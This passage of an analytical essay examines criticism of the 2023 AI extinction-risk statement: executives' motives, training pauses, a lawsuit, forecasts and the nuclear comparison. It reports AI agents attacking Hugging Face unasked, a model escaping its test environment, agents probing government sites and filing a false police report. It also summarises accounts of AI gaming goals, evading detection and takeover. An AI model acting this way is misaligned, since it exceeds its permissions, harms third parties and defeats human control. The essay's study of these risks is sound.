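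Anthropic could still profit from such rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from that September, Amodei (2026) wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down together, the companies in front stay in front. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, doubted that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest could ever align. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei was very worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

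### Whether the signers could have paused

Whittaker told the Guardian that the executives who signed "could actually pause" AI if they wanted to. She compared them to a president who announces that someone should issue an executive order.

Amodei has since argued that a pause did not make sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He said it would have been like trying to "study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He changed his mind in 2026 because AI was speeding up the development of new AI and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. His argument is consistent with signing the Statement, since a person can warn of a danger before believing it is time to slow down. In making it, however, he also concedes Whittaker's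 point that the executives had a choice.

Competition is the other common defence. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. In Fast Company, Whittaker had more bluntly recommended that workers withhold their labour together, which the signatories do not threaten to do.

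Amodei then tested how much one company could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. But he also announces that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend, and to protect it from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

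In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

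Another of Amodei's promises may matter more. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty and can't show exactly what a delay achieves, but they do show why a delay can hurt a company without helping anyone else much.

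Even people who fear extinction were divided over the gesture. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the slower speed to 85. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used the time for later stages anyway.

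Another commenter there defended the company using made-up odds. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when a competitor does, the commenter argued, then the world becomes less safe if Anthropic alone stops. The arithmetic is sound, but every laboratory that thinks it is the most careful can make the same argument, and they can't all be the most careful.

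OpenAI has also paused training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In late September it paused again, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they also protected the company. Still, Whittaker was right that executives could halt training when they chose to. A halt long enough to reduce the danger much would probably also have to cover research and other companies.

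### The warnings in court

The executives' warnings began to look like a legal liability in November 2026, when Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and asked the court to bar further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the suit cites Amodei and Musk on AI's potential to destroy civilisation. The suit also accuses the companies of treating their development of unsafe products as inevitable, much as Vice had accused the signers in 2023.

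The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint sets out the companies' warnings and then says that the "Defendants are not wrong". It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares, which warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. A company has a selfish reason to put such a warning in a filing, because shareholders can sue over risks that it hid. But Anthropic's warning now helps people who want a court to shut down the company's main business.

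The complaint also bears on Gebru's worry about agency, because these plaintiffs treat a machine's independence as part of the case against its maker. The complaint describes AI agents "acting without human control" when they tried to hack a university library and filed a false police report, and it blames the companies for building systems they could not control.

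## Whether there was evidence, and whether AI belonged beside nuclear war

Some critics set aside the companies' motives and objected that the signers had given no reason to believe AI could kill everyone. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, complained within days that they had offered "no tangible scenario". Gizmodo ran his article as *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, and the website Freethink as *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. Cristianini knew many of the signers and thought they meant well. But CAIS's website listed eight broad kinds of risk, and he could see a route to the death of eight billion people in only one of them, the use of AI in weapons. Even there, CAIS seemed to worry mainly about chemical weapons, which treaties already ban.

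Failing to describe a scenario doesn't show that none exists. LeCun went further than Cristianini and argued that there was none. At a press event in Paris that June, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He thought that machines as clever as people were many years away, that a machine would have no wish to take over, and that people would not build one they knew to be unsafe. Any one of these claims, if true, would remove much of the worry, so the signers needed to answer each of them.

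### How far off dangerous AI was

Lazar and colleagues also thought the danger was distant. They argued that any signers who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should want the data centres shut down at once. The rest, they argued, must be expecting a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, and should meanwhile give more weight to harms that people can reduce now. They believed that most signers expected this advance to take a long time.

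The dilemma leaves out anyone who thinks the danger might be five or ten years away, which is too distant to justify closing data centres but close enough to need attention. Bengio took roughly this position in July 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argued that new laws and treaties can take years or decades, so governments have to start before they know when the danger will arrive. He also noted that most AI researchers, himself included, had not expected anything as capable as ChatGPT for decades.

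Forecasters have since erred in the same direction. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could cause extinction, as saying that a week earlier forecasters had expected a solution in 2035.

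In May 2023 Goudarzi wrote that large language models "aren't very good at innovating", but they are now. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made fun of the older view in the title of a blog post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and then had to explain to indignant readers that he was joking. The proof doesn't settle whether Claude understands mathematics, which is closer to what *Stochastic Parrots* doubted. But Bengio had argued that we should judge a system's danger by what it can achieve, however it does it.

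Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought many people had misread it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he wrote that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that an AI with general human ability would not have needed the guidance. This is a fair reply to anyone who says AGI has arrived, but it gives much less support to the 2023 view that AGI was so far off that governments could deal with it later.

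Researchers now argue over shorter periods. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed the chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil put it at around 20%, even though his median date for full automation is 2040.

LeCun, who is much less worried, dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as science fiction in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said current AI was not clever enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, only reproduced knowledge people had already built up. He expects progress to be gradual in many fields, so that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule humanity.

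Software is a large exception, because AI research consists largely of writing and testing it. Bengio warned in 2024 that an AI as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, which might advance AI from human-level to superhuman ability in months. If he is right, slow progress in other fields would offer little protection.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term. But in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he objects mainly to the harm such talk does when it dominates public debate. That is a version of the distraction claim, and it gives no reason to think superintelligent machines won't be built.

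### Whether a machine would need to want power

LeCun called the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", meaning that people want to dominate one another and wrongly assume that clever machines would too.

That same month, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published an account that doesn't depend on that assumption. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, competitive pressure, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI, and describes how small examples of each might grow into catastrophes. In its newsletter, CAIS stressed that people could lose control of an AI that never became conscious or decided to overthrow anyone. Developers train a system on something they can measure, such as the time people spend scrolling, because they can't measure what they want. If they train it not to break the law, it may learn only to avoid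 getting caught. A system may also acquire money and influence because they help with almost any goal.

Bengio described a similar problem. Developers give an AI a main goal and safety instructions in ordinary language. If the AI can't easily achieve the goal while respecting every reasonable reading of the instructions, it will tend to find a reading that lets it achieve the goal, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes. An AI smarter than the best legal team would probably find more of them. Bengio added that some people might give an AI the goal of preserving itself because they value intelligence over humanity.

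The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports this. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Amodei said nobody had asked for the attack. Both can be right if people set the agents a task and the agents chose the attack as a way of doing it. CAIS and Bengio had described that kind of failure, which doesn't require an urge to dominate. However, the attack was a break-in at a software company, and its harm fell far short of extinction.

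### Whether people would build an unsafe system

LeCun also said in 2023, as Taylor reported it, that people could always switch an AI off, and that they would not build one if they saw it was dangerous. He compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers did make turbojets reliable, but they could learn from the failures of earlier engines, and an AI failure that killed everyone would leave no one to learn from it.

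Bengio doubted that companies would hold back. Fossil fuel firms and the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, had put profit before safety. He also thought uncertainty about AI made it easy for developers to convince themselves they would solve the problem in time.

LeCun's explanation of the 2026 incidents counts against him here. He calls them "totally preventable" and blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He also thinks many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, a leading company ran an unsafe system that it could have made safe. OpenAI's pauses in training later that year support his point about the off switch, since people could still stop the training, but they did so only after something had gone wrong.

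### From ability to extinction

Greater ability doesn't by itself show that AI would kill everyone. A computer can check the steps in Alpöge's proof, and finding the proof required no power over the physical world. To cause extinction, an AI or its user would need a goal that led to it and a way to reach everyone, and every defence would have to fail.

CAIS's *Overview* only partly supplies the scenario that Cristianini wanted. It describes causes of catastrophe in detail, but it counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, even without extinction. The newsletter's account of rogue AI also stops short of extinction, ending with people dependent on machines whose course they can't change. Bengio comes closer. He argued that people seldom use biological weapons in war because a disease can also kill the attacker's own side, and that an AI intent on eliminating humanity would have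 no such reason to hold back. This scenario is tangible, but it assumes an AI that wants everyone dead and can get a pathogen made and released.

Nobody can calculate the probability of such a chain of events. Some critics compare worrying about it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even a tiny probability decisive. Bengio answered that the probability isn't tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. But he compared such figures to economists' long-term predictions and said they were not enough on their own to drive policy.

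CAIS's newsletter cited weaker evidence, a poll of chief executives at a Yale conference. In the poll, 42% agreed that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years and the other 58% said it could never happen, though neither group had much basis for such confidence. According to Taylor, 119 people answered, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola.

Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Cristianini placed it on those who claim that AI could cause extinction, as a criminal court places it on the prosecution. Bengio wanted "very strong evidence" before anyone concluded that there was nothing to worry about, much as drug regulators require evidence that a new medicine is safe. The regulators' rule seems better for a technology that companies are still developing and whose worst failure would be irreversible. It justifies precautions, but it isn't evidence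 that extinction is likely.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, distinguishes an AI takeover from human extinction. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as thinking it "reasonably likely many people would die", but he also considered a takeover that people survive.

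Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported Christiano's estimate of about 10% for the coming year. Christiano also told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. The second estimate may be higher because an AI able to seize power might not do so, though the two may also rest on different assumptions. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether such an AI would seize power, debating how future AIs would treat people and how much it means that present ones are mostly nice.

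### What "alongside" meant

Someone can accept that AI might cause extinction and still reject the comparison with nuclear war. The statement's word "alongside" could mean that AI is as likely as nuclear war to end humanity, that the result would be as bad, or that governments should give both the same priority. The third reading fits the grammar best, because the sentence is about what should be "a global priority".

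Few people read the Statement that closely. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) headlined its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the dangers. Vice reported a warning that AI had "as much of a possibility to cause extinction" as pandemics and nuclear war, a claim about probability that the Statement doesn't make. In the New York Times, Roose wrote of a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars", which could refer to size, probability or priority. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, came closest to the text with its headline for O'Brien's report, "Letter says mitigating threat must be priority". Journalists were not solely to blame for the stronger readings, since CAIS's own headline was one of them.

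Extinction would be worse than almost any pandemic, so it could deserve equal priority even if it is less likely. But its probability still has to be more than negligible, so the objection about evidence applies even on the mildest reading of the statement.

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed the Statement and regretted it within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the Statement as a call to put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and to give it as much effort as future pandemics get, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", quoted Lazar and colleagues with approval, and resolved to stop signing group statements.

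Schneier's post is awkward for CAIS, which wanted the list of names to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The sentence was broad enough for people to sign without agreeing on details or even, in Schneier's case, without believing in the risk it names. He is only one signer, though, and there is no evidence of how many others read the sentence as he did.

Luccioni rejected the comparison for another reason, telling Vice that it was misleading to put AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics". She said those were already affecting millions of people, while extinction from AI was "very hypothetical". The Statement doesn't mention climate change, an omission that Lazar and colleagues criticised. Luccioni's point holds for pandemics, since COVID-19 had killed millions. It is weaker for nuclear war, which the Statement does mention, because a full-scale nuclear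 war has never happened either, though in 2023 the weapons existed and their effects were well known.

### The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had unusual authority to judge the comparison between AI and nuclear war. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded it in 1945, and it sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic yearly estimate of how close humanity is to a man-made catastrophe.

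The Bulletin's article on the day of the release was sceptical. Goudarzi quoted Bender's tweet and asked why anyone would release and keep improving a technology they feared so gravely. She wrote that AI was not a tsunami and that people could put the brakes on. A week later, the Columbia Journalism Review asked the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, whether this criticism was odd coming from a publication whose founders had helped to build the bomb. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), he replied that the article had merely reported the Statement and mentioned differing views, which understates how sceptical it was.

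Mecklin thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to start managing AI. He also said the Bulletin's staff and contributors often disagreed, and pointed to a Newsweek article, "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century", which the Bulletin's chief executive had co-written. Critics can therefore cite Goudarzi and supporters the chief executive, but neither spoke for the whole organisation.

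The board that sets the Clock has been more cautious than either of them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (January 2024) called the existence of a separate existential risk from AI "highly contested". The board reasoned that AI could do physical harm only through a link to devices that act on the world. If someone connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, humanity would be in danger, but the danger would come from the weapons. This distinction matters less than it seems, because anyone deciding whether to connect an AI to such a device still needs to know how the AI will behave. The board also said that bad decisions to put AI in control of important physical systems could pose existential threats.

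Two years later the board moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) discusses AI in the design of new pathogens, the spread of false information and nuclear command, where heavy dependence on systems that nobody can inspect "could present a serious danger". It mostly treats AI as making other dangers worse, including pandemics and nuclear war, the two that the Statement lists beside AI. It makes no separate claim that AI might cause extinction. However, the board published it in January, before the attack on Hugging Face and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

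### What the bomb can teach

Tim Wu, a former White House technology adviser, objected to nuclear comparisons the week before CAIS published the Statement. In a Washington Post interview that The Spokesman-Review reprinted, he said AI was already causing clear harms but was not "yet shown to be like nuclear technology".

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, whom the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) introduced as security experts, argued in *Today's AI Threat* that comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. They preferred a comparison with nuclear winter, the long disruption that could follow when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. They wrote that AI was already disrupting societies through disinformation and polarisation, and that the effects could spread in ways that are hard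 to predict. Their comparison takes more account of present harms, but it isn't necessarily milder, because famine after a nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions.

Hendrycks defended the analogy in the press release, saying, "We need to be having the conversations that nuclear scientists were having" before the atomic bomb existed. He added that countries had worked together to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed "the same level of effort". Altman had already suggested an international agency that would inspect AI systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. This kind of cooperation requires some way to check whether countries keep their promises, but it does not require AI to resemble a bomb physically.

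Bengio thought this was the hard part. Countries have a common interest in avoiding extinction, he wrote, but AI is mostly software, which is easy to change and hide. He saw some hope in the advanced chips that train the largest models, because very few companies can make them and engineers might design them to run only approved code. More efficient training methods could defeat such controls, and so could the theft of a finished model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

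Yudkowsky used a nuclear comparison again after Alpöge's proof. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he likened the result to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the stockpile would not be immediately deadly, but the same process might soon produce uranium that was. Physicists can measure how far uranium is from weapons grade, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is from one that could end humanity.
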